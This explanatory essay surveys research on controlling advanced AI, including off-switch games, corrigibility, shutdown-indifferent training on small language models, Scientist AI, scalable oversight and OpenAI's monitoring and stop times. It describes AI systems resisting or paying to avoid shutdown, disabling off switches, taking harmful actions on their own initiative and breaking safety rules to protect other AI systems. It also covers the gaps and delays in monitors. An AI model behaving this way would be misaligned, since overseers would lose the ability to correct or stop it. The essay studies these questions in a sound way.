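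A gatekeeper can also refuse any program it cannot certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. No such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify that the safe will stay shut. A gatekeeper would still lose very little by refusing the program.

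Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program can catch every forbidden action, but no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program. A time limit makes it decidable whether a program is safe, though in the worst case the checker has to run the program for nearly the whole limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the undecidable cases came mainly from adversaries and seldom from typical programs.

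A developer could choose to run only programs proved safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from a finite set of operations with proofs of alignment and requiring it to halt after a finite number of steps. They agree that nobody can check an arbitrary model after it is built, and conclude that the guarantee has to come from the architecture.

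Frontier developers do not build models this way. Training produces a network that works, but no proof of what the network will never do. The main obstacle to such a proof is the network's size rather than undecidability, since a network with frozen weights and a limit on its output performs a finite computation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a result that verifying even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The problem is harder still for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that particular networks may be easier to verify.

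Current verifiers work only on models far smaller than frontier models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that beyond about ten million parameters, verifiers run out of time or give answers too loose to be useful. Frontier models have at least ten thousand times as many parameters. *BEAVER* (2025) reports that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible, but it offers a partial workaround, a method that computes guaranteed bounds on a probability and tightens them the longer it runs. A developer can stop it at any point and still have valid bounds.

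Even a faster verifier would need a definition of harm. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a routine that harms people. Nobody has written a formal specification of harm that covers both a persuasive lie and a subtly flawed drug design. The rejoinder is therefore strong against anyone who promises a proof about the model itself, but it is much weaker against proofs about the ordinary software that controls which files and networks the model can reach.

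A safety certificate may also no longer hold once a system learns and changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Melo and colleagues suggest restricting AI to finite, halting machines, which makes it possible to check one version but doesn't extend the guarantee to the versions it turns itself into. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. He adds that using another AI to do the checks doesn't help, because a system able to audit a general learner would itself be general and need auditing.

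This result has the same limit as the halting proof. A developer that can reject every modification that comes without a proof does not need an algorithm that judges every possible modification. With current methods, however, this policy would block nearly all further training, so a company that wants its model to keep learning must rely on evidence weaker than proof.

### More possibilities than responses

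Aguirre also appeals to the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre says roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. In Ashby's version, if 1,000 different disturbances can occur and a regulator has 10 possible responses, there will be at least 100 different outcomes (1,000 ÷ 10), however well the regulator chooses.

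This assumes that, for any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, the regulator has to use at least one response for 100 or more disturbances, which then produce at least 100 different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator would need 1,000 responses.

Ashby's condition often fails, which makes regulation easier. Closing a window keeps out rain, hail and snow equally well. Cutting the power to an isolated computer leaves it in the same state whatever it was doing. The condition is closer to holding for an agent with internet access, because switching the agent off doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the software it has changed, and these differ from case to case.

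People can also reduce what the system can affect. If barriers let only 50 of the 1,000 disturbances through, the minimum drops to 5 outcomes. If they let 10 through, the law no longer prevents the regulator from holding the outcome constant. Variety is also not always a problem. If a system could produce 100 different correct proofs of a theorem, all 100 outcomes would be acceptable to its users.

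People want a general learner because it can do many things, so narrowing it makes it less useful. A system limited to ten harmless actions may not be worth building. Ashby's law makes this trade-off between usefulness and control precise, but it doesn't show that every useful system is impossible to control.

Aguirre thinks people clearly could not control a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ too much in speed and range of action for "control" to mean anything. The comparison captures the gap in understanding, but people, unlike the fern, design the system and decide which machines it can use, at least at first. The two sides disagree about how much people can achieve by making these choices well.

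### Why very different goals may lead to the same behaviour

Suppose one company tells an AI system to make money and another tells its system to reduce pollution. Both systems will do better if they stay switched on, have more computers and can stop people from interfering. Agents with different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Aguirre compares this to corporations, which seek profit but also acquire political influence and keep secrets because doing so helps them make money. He thinks any highly competent agent would behave similarly, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

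Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between the states of a small world and a reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals across many reward functions.

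In a small example of the theorem, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then pick any one of nine others. If the ten states have ten different values, and those values are shuffled in every possible way, being off has the highest value in a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, the best plan is to stay on. The theorem generalises this. When one choice leads to a larger set of lasting futures, and that set contains a copy of what the other choice offers, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This holds whatever the starting values are, because the result comes from the structure of the choices.

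However, the proof covers optimal policies, which training doesn't produce. A trained network tends to behave in ways that earned reward during training, and it may not be optimising for anything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the argument to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that someone could redirect them toward a wide range of goals. This brings the result closer to real systems but doesn't show that any particular system seeks power.

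A larger limitation is how the theorem counts goals. Shuffling treats every arrangement of values as equally relevant, but developers do not choose goals at random. If they can reliably train a system to value being switched off on request, it does not matter that nine tenths of possible goals would favor avoiding shutdown. MIRI answers that developers have no reliable way to give a system a goal. The argument's practical force therefore depends more on MIRI's claim about training than on the theorem.

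An agent might also try to stay switched on without trying to take power away from people. It might keep its options open by finishing its work early. To resist its operators, it would also need the ability and the opportunity, and experiments have to test whether current models show any such tendency. Instrumental convergence is still a reason to worry about more than random faults, because it suggests that systems with badly chosen goals would tend to fail in the same way, by keeping people from correcting them.

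### Overseers who are too slow

Keep The Future Human uses the example of a chief executive running a large company. She can't follow everything that happens, but with the right people in place she can understand the overall picture and make decisions. If everyone else worked a hundred times faster than she does, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or twenty ordinary weeks, during one of her eight-hour days. If reviewing work took her as long as doing it herself, she could check 1% of what a single employee produced.

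This argument does not depend on what the employees want. Even perfectly loyal employees might commit the company to something the boss would have forbidden, because they made the decision while she was at lunch. Aguirre expects that a boss in her position, whose system kept giving good advice, would eventually do little more than click "yes, go ahead".

An overseer needs to match a system's speed only if the system can act without waiting for approval. A bank can hold a large payment until a second person signs, however quickly a computer prepared it. Automatic stops can handle events too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading after a steep fall in prices. Such stops work when people can describe the problem in advance and stopping is safe. But a system that learns general skills may cause problems nobody thought to describe, and a system defending a hospital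 against a cyberattack can't simply stop.

A chief executive who made the company wait for approval of every decision would also face the competitive pressure that Ball describes. Yet Aguirre himself proposes legal limits on how much computation AI systems may use when they run, partly to stop them from operating too quickly, which treats speed as something people can choose. His comparison is a good argument against running powerful systems at full speed with a human nominally in charge, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody could run them more slowly.

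### Perfect control and adequate control

The proofs about halting and self-modification rule out perfect control, meaning a general method that always clears safe systems and stops dangerous ones. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Nobody has that kind of control over an employee or an airliner either. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that the programs are safe, and that approximate checks could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero.

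Whether such an error rate is good enough depends on how low it is. A thousand powerful systems running for a century would accumulate 36.5 million system-days. If each system has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing an irreversible catastrophe, at least one catastrophe is practically certain. If the chance is one in a trillion, the risk over the whole century is about 1 in 27,000. The impossibility proofs apply equally to both cases, because both error rates are above zero.

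The calculation treats failures as independent accidents. Convergent goals matter because a capable system whose goals led it to avoid correction would search for gaps in its checks, and might submit exactly the adversarial programs that rarely occurred in Pérez-Acle's random samples. Speed matters because it leaves less time to catch an error, and requisite variety matters because there is more to catch when a system can reach more. These arguments bear on adequate control, but they depend on facts about training, access and competition, so none is as certain as a theorem.

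Yampolskiy thinks that partial control would probably not be enough in most cases, and he notes the view that people will get only one chance at the hardest case. If the first serious failure of a self-improving superintelligence would be final, he is right that people cannot rely on learning from their mistakes. The single-chance argument doesn't apply to weaker systems, whose failures people survive and study.

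### Prohibiting superintelligence

Impossibility proofs don't necessarily lead to a ban. Haider accepts them and recommends risk management, with monitoring and human intervention. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, say that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify halting the development of superintelligence, an argument that doesn't depend on an impossibility proof. Supporters of a ban need to show that the risk is large and that less restrictive measures can't reduce it in time.

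In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. The statement is short and does not specify how a government would enforce the prohibition.

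Scher and colleagues work out one version in detail, an international agreement led by the United States and China. It uses the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a rough indicator of capability:

- Countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of both.
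- Authorities would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, and then possibly other action to disrupt their projects.

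People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But its upper limit on computation is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much as the agreement would allow.

The research restrictions are the most contentious part of the plan, but it needs them because better algorithms have been cutting the computation required for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level anyone would be monitoring.

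Aguirre would also cap computation, and he would impose strict legal liability on developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would shield developers of more limited systems from this liability, to steer the industry toward what he calls Tool AI. Companies could keep making money under his plan, which may make it easier to adopt than a ban that governments enforce mainly through inspections.

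One objection is that governments will not agree to any of this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist and propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also doubt that partial participation would achieve much, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. A country that expects others to cheat has little reason to sign, so much of the proposal concerns inspection.

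Inspectors might also be measuring the wrong thing, because caps on training don't limit improvements that come from how people run a model. A better harness, like the one behind GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, requires no new training. Scher and colleagues warn that if a dangerous model already exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more intrusive. Models have become considerably more capable since the group drafted its plan in 2025, so a freeze that began now would leave more powerful systems in circulation than one that began then.

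Critics also worry about giving governments the power to track chips, monitor training and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues agree that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they consider the alternative worse, since one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who would let the race continue unregulated, but it is less convincing against someone who prefers strict licensing, which could limit private power with less surveillance.

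A ban would have drawbacks even if it worked perfectly. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo beneficial capabilities, and delay can lead to deaths, as it can with self-driving cars. Exceptions for specialised AI would preserve the benefits that do not require general systems. Aguirre believes that tools could deliver most of the benefits, while the companies building general learners are betting that tools could not.

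It is also unclear when a ban would end. Großmann criticises MIRI for proposing to stop AI development until researchers solve alignment, as though they could solve it once and for all. He thinks alignment has no fixed target, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. If he is right, a ban that waits for a complete solution would be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest a more attainable condition, a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work. Even that would not be enough for Yampolskiy, who thinks no record of success would make a superintelligence completely safe.

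## The view that they can be controlled if designed for it

Some researchers accept that agents with very different goals may all resist interference, but attribute this to how developers build AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces the problem to a standard assumption in his field, that people give a machine an objective and the machine then pursues it. In his example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

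Stuart Russell proposes building machines that try to do what people want, start out uncertain about what that is, and learn it from what people say and do. Researchers call this an assistance game, because the person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows directly. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine learns that it was probably about to do something unwanted, so it has a reason to let the person switch it off.

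### The off-switch game

Russell and three co-authors reduced this idea to a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much that action is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

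Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a perfectly informed person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to wait because the person will veto the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

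Real people make mistakes, however. Let e be the rate at which the person errs, by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e, or 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below about 18%. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
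|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

A robot defers less as it becomes more confident. One that is 60% sure will defer to a fairly careless person, but one that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is almost never wrong. This is awkward for a general learner, because the design relies on the robot learning what people want, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to wait for them.

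Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative. μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value U, and the variance σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, so its slope π′ measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's true value. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. When σ² shrinks towards zero, only the second term is left, and it is negative if there is any chance that the person will overrule the robot.

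Sometimes a machine should not defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a car that can detect when its passenger's judgement is too poor to rely on could also classify an adult the same way.

### When the machine misjudges people

The main objection to assistance games is that the robot relies on its own estimates of what people want and how often they err. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot has wrongly concluded that the chance is 90%, and the person errs a quarter of the time. The robot values waiting for the person's decision at 6.25 and acting at 7, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 2.5. The robot bypasses a useful veto because of the mistake that the veto could have corrected. In the extreme case, a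 robot that assigns zero probability to the action being harmful will interpret every attempt to stop it as human error.

Designers could try to prevent this by keeping the robot very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful. The robot is most useful to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, and a general learner has a great many. Their game has only one round, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

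In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the approach by pointing out that people can do more than press a shutdown button. They can also explain why they want a system to stop and how worried they are. A machine that receives an urgent warning should raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which may be enough to make shutting down its best option. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but would rather drop it once he tells it to. He grants that machines will not always do what people want, but he thinks this falls well short of showing that a machine would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

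In the game's terms, someone who explains their reasons should have a lower error rate, so a machine should defer to them even when it is quite confident. This is a good reply if the machine's model of people is roughly right, but a machine that has concluded its operators are confused may discount their explanations too.

*The Off-Switch Game* is a mathematical analysis and does not involve a language model. Applying it to one would run into the problem MIRI raises, that developers cannot reliably give a trained network a particular goal, presumably including the goal of satisfying preferences the network is unsure about.

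### Corrigibility

Another approach is to specify how a system should respond to correction, whatever its goals are. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Thorstad lists their four requirements. The system should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
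- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as it changes

It is surprisingly hard to write a goal that produces all of this. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points by carrying on and none if someone presses its shutdown button. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If its designers offer 20 points for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it. One solution, which researchers call utility indifference, is to give the agent exactly 10 points for being shut down, so that it has no preference either way.

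But an agent that is indifferent to whether the button works will leave it broken if fixing it would lower the agent's score by one point, which violates the third requirement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result in the 2015 paper as an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and his co-authors admitted that they had not shown that any proposal met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

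*Human Control* (2023) identifies further assumptions that would make indifference sufficient for a system to shut down on instruction and benefit its user. The person has to stay vigilant and keep the ability to shut down the system and any other agents it creates. The system has to treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside for it. Even then, the guarantee is weak. The assumption about caution is hard to satisfy in practice, because checking with people takes time and a careful system may lose out to a less careful one.

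Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proved in 2024 that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. As Thorstad explains it, the theorem covers agents that meet six conditions. Most are standard rules of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with its button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

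Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not meet this last condition once someone had asked it to shut down, because it would distinguish between obeying the request and defying it even if everything afterwards were the same. The objection is plausible, but it assumes that developers can train a system to care about people's wishes, and Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if they fail.

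*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims a more positive result: a design that is provably corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which the players can't observe everything. For longer periods, and for agents that create further agents, it proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation. The design assumes a mildly vigilant human, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned each of its safety values, which developers can try to measure. However, a system with a small average error on the situations it was trained on may still be badly wrong in an unfamiliar one, and a general learner will meet many of those.

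### Agents that do not care when they are shut down

Results like Thornley's theorem assume that an agent has complete preferences, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. A POST agent prefers earning more to earning less within an hour, but has no preference between operating for one hour and operating for two, however much it would earn in each.

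Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent to maximise its expected results while ignoring the probabilities of being shut down at different times. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of a short run, in which it would earn 10 points, and a long run, in which it would earn 30. It could raise the chance of a long run to 90% by giving up 2 points to persuade its operator not to interfere. An ordinary agent would do this, because its expected score would rise from 20 to 26 (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 28). A POST agent would leave the operator alone, because it would earn 8 points instead of 10 in a short run and 28 instead of 30 in a long one.

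This is meant to work even if the agent's other goals are bad, because the agent would still not give anything up to avoid being shut down. Work outside Thornley's project also supports combining uncertainty with incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

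Thornley and five co-authors have tested a way to train such agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, place an agent in a small grid where it collects coins. In one example it has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent runs through the same grid 32 times and earns this reward for each coin it collects:

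reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. i is the number of the current run, k is the number of run lengths available, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant below 1, which Cullen and colleagues set to 0.9. If the agent chose the long run twice, then on its third run the best coin earns 0.9 if it chooses long again and about 1.11 if it chooses short. Repeating a choice therefore costs reward. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

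Small agents trained this way learned to vary their run length in grids they had never seen. Depending on the training algorithm, they were also 11% or 18% better than conventionally trained agents at collecting the coins available in a run of the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on the forum LessWrong adds tests of two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts describing short and long tasks. Training lowered Qwen's probability of choosing the long option from over 99% to close to 50%. The harder test used prompts unlike the ones in training, in which a model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely, much like the agent persuading its operator.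 The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, paying was each model's most likely answer to more than half the prompts, and afterwards to almost none.

These results show that the training changes more than the exact behaviour it rewards. But a 30% chance of paying to influence shutdown is far too high for a safeguard. The models also chose from lists of options rather than working on real tasks, and both are much smaller than frontier models. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score in runs of every length. The researchers plan to test more complex agents in realistic software environments.

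Thorstad objects that indifference to shutdown makes an agent less useful. Suppose an agent in the grid can collect 1 coin in a short run and 1,000 in a long one. If it picks a length at random, it collects 500.5 coins on average, about half of what it could get. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of the run. Thorstad calls the loss of coins a safety tax. He doubts that it is justified, since he thinks the evidence that future agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe is weak.

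Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that preferred longer runs would be liable to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the loss of usefulness would be smaller outside the experiment's grid, where an agent usually can't choose how long it will run. It would take the chances of shutdown as given and do its job as well as possible. The researchers say they still need to test this. The loss would be greatest in jobs where a good worker would make an effort to keep going, such as running a power station through a storm.

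The agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. According to the LessWrong discussion, POST alone does not prevent this, but exact copies would be just as indifferent, making a different kind of agent would require a new training process, and a POST agent would not sacrifice anything to hide the attempt. This is reassuring only if somebody is watching, and an agent that can use ordinary software might find it easy to start a different model that someone else has already trained.

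### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, wants to build AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world (affordances). Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its estimates. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing the idea, says that a system's understanding can be kept separate from preferences, however deep that understanding is.

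In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues made a formal case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They suspect there are two ways that today's models acquire goals nobody specified. Models that learn to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and further training then rewards them for the effect their answers have on people. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems.

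To avoid imitation, developers would relabel the training data. If a web page states that a bank is sound, the data would record that the page made this claim on a certain date. The system, called the Predictor, would have to estimate whether the bank is sound, because that is one possible explanation for the claim. Users could ask it what is true rather than what a person would probably write.

The other safeguard is in how the Predictor is trained. A forecaster rewarded for being right might learn to make its forecasts come true, for example by predicting a bank run and so frightening customers into withdrawing their money. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They would never adjust it, or choose between versions of it, because of what its predictions caused after release. The Predictor could still forecast a bank run, and even the effect of announcing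 that forecast, but its training would not reward it for causing one.

A separate program, the guardrail, would use the Predictor to estimate how much more likely an answer or action is to cause harm than doing nothing, and would withhold it if the difference was too large. This partly avoids a problem with the impossibility proofs, the lack of a formal definition of harm, because the guardrail can use descriptions of harm in ordinary language and relies on probabilities rather than proof.

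Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible ones at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if one in a billion Predictors is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

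The bound is simple, so the case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plot needed 20 false assurances and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. In a neural network, however, many answers depend on the same internal features, so one flaw could cause many errors at once. They also argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards dangerous behaviour, but this is a plausibility argument rather than a measurement.

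LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the framework a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI, but for now the case is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they leave important parts of the design as requirements for others to meet. They also acknowledge that the Predictor might have knowledge it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal. The experiments on Qwen and Llama, though modest, are therefore closer to a test on large models than anything in this formal case.

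Even if the Predictor works as intended, users can turn it into an agent. Someone who wants to get rich could use it to predict which of 1,000 possible next steps is most likely to make them rich, carry out that step, and repeat. This loop pursues a goal even though the Predictor has none. The convergent goals would also return, because if stopping regulators from interfering would raise the chance of success, an accurate Predictor would predict that.

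Bengio and colleagues expect people to build such agents. They reply that the agents' goals would then be in ordinary code that people can read, rather than hidden in a network, and that the guardrail would check each step. The Predictor could also supervise agents built by other methods. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the patch's consequences before it was installed. *AI Safety*, which gives this example, recommends combining such forecasts with independent verification and operational controls.

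This answers the worry about hidden goals well, but it does little against a user who wants to do harm. Anyone who controls the surrounding code can raise the guardrail's threshold or delete the check. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. Developers would therefore have to restrict who could query the Predictor without a guardrail, but companies that make money from agents would have a reason to loosen those restrictions.

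## The view that control can be kept step by step

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, expect to stay in control of the kind of AI they already build by improving their safeguards with each generation. On this view, developers only need safeguards good enough for the next model, and what they learn from that model helps them prepare for the one after it. Nobody needs to know today how to control a superintelligence. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models."

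If this is right, Yampolskiy's argument that people get only one chance doesn't apply. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, finds alignment easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times and still recover. He doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly. He also says that models trained on human writing understand human values fairly well from the start, which researchers once doubted was possible. But a model can understand people's values without sharing them.

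The approach depends on how much more capable each model is than the last and how long people have to study it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that they needed more time, so they now combine better safeguards with proposals for slower development.

### Training models to accept oversight

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model's weights so that the second scores its answers highly. If raters consistently prefer answers in which the first model accepts a correction or stops on request, that model becomes more likely to do so.

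This is weaker than corrigibility as Soares et al. defined it, because it makes cooperative behaviour more common without proving that the model will always cooperate. Developers rely on testing to find the exceptions. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. It found several problems, including agents that took harmful actions on their own initiative. At first, the company did not know what caused these problems or which fixes would work beyond the scenarios where it had found them. It has since changed its training data and rewards, and reports that its models' alignment has improved substantially.

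The step-by-step approach should work this way, with a developer finding a fault in a model too weak to do great harm and training the next one differently. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and it covers only faults the company's tests could detect.

### Scalable oversight

People can reward good work only if they can recognise it. In 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, they wrote that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", as quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for judging the work of such systems with the help of AI.

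Suppose an agent writes 10,000 lines of code and a person has time to read 200. A second model can read all of it, pick out the 20 passages most likely to contain a fault and explain what might be wrong with each. The person then only has to judge the explanations. In another method, called debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They also break tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check, or use a trusted, weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

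These methods work best when checking work is easier than doing it. Following a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one, but a flaw in a research plan may not show for a year. The helper can also miss the same errors as the model it checks, or hide errors it finds. Experiments are needed to show whether weaker overseers can judge much stronger systems.

Anthropic already uses a simple form of assisted review. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which its engineers had missed, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is a large improvement on human review alone, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs.

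### Monitoring

Monitoring looks for bad behaviour while a system is working. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which small programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

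By November, OpenAI could cut off its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond. If people have an hour to stop an agent that works a hundred times faster than a person, it could do two and a half weeks' work in that time. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, which a less careful competitor could avoid.

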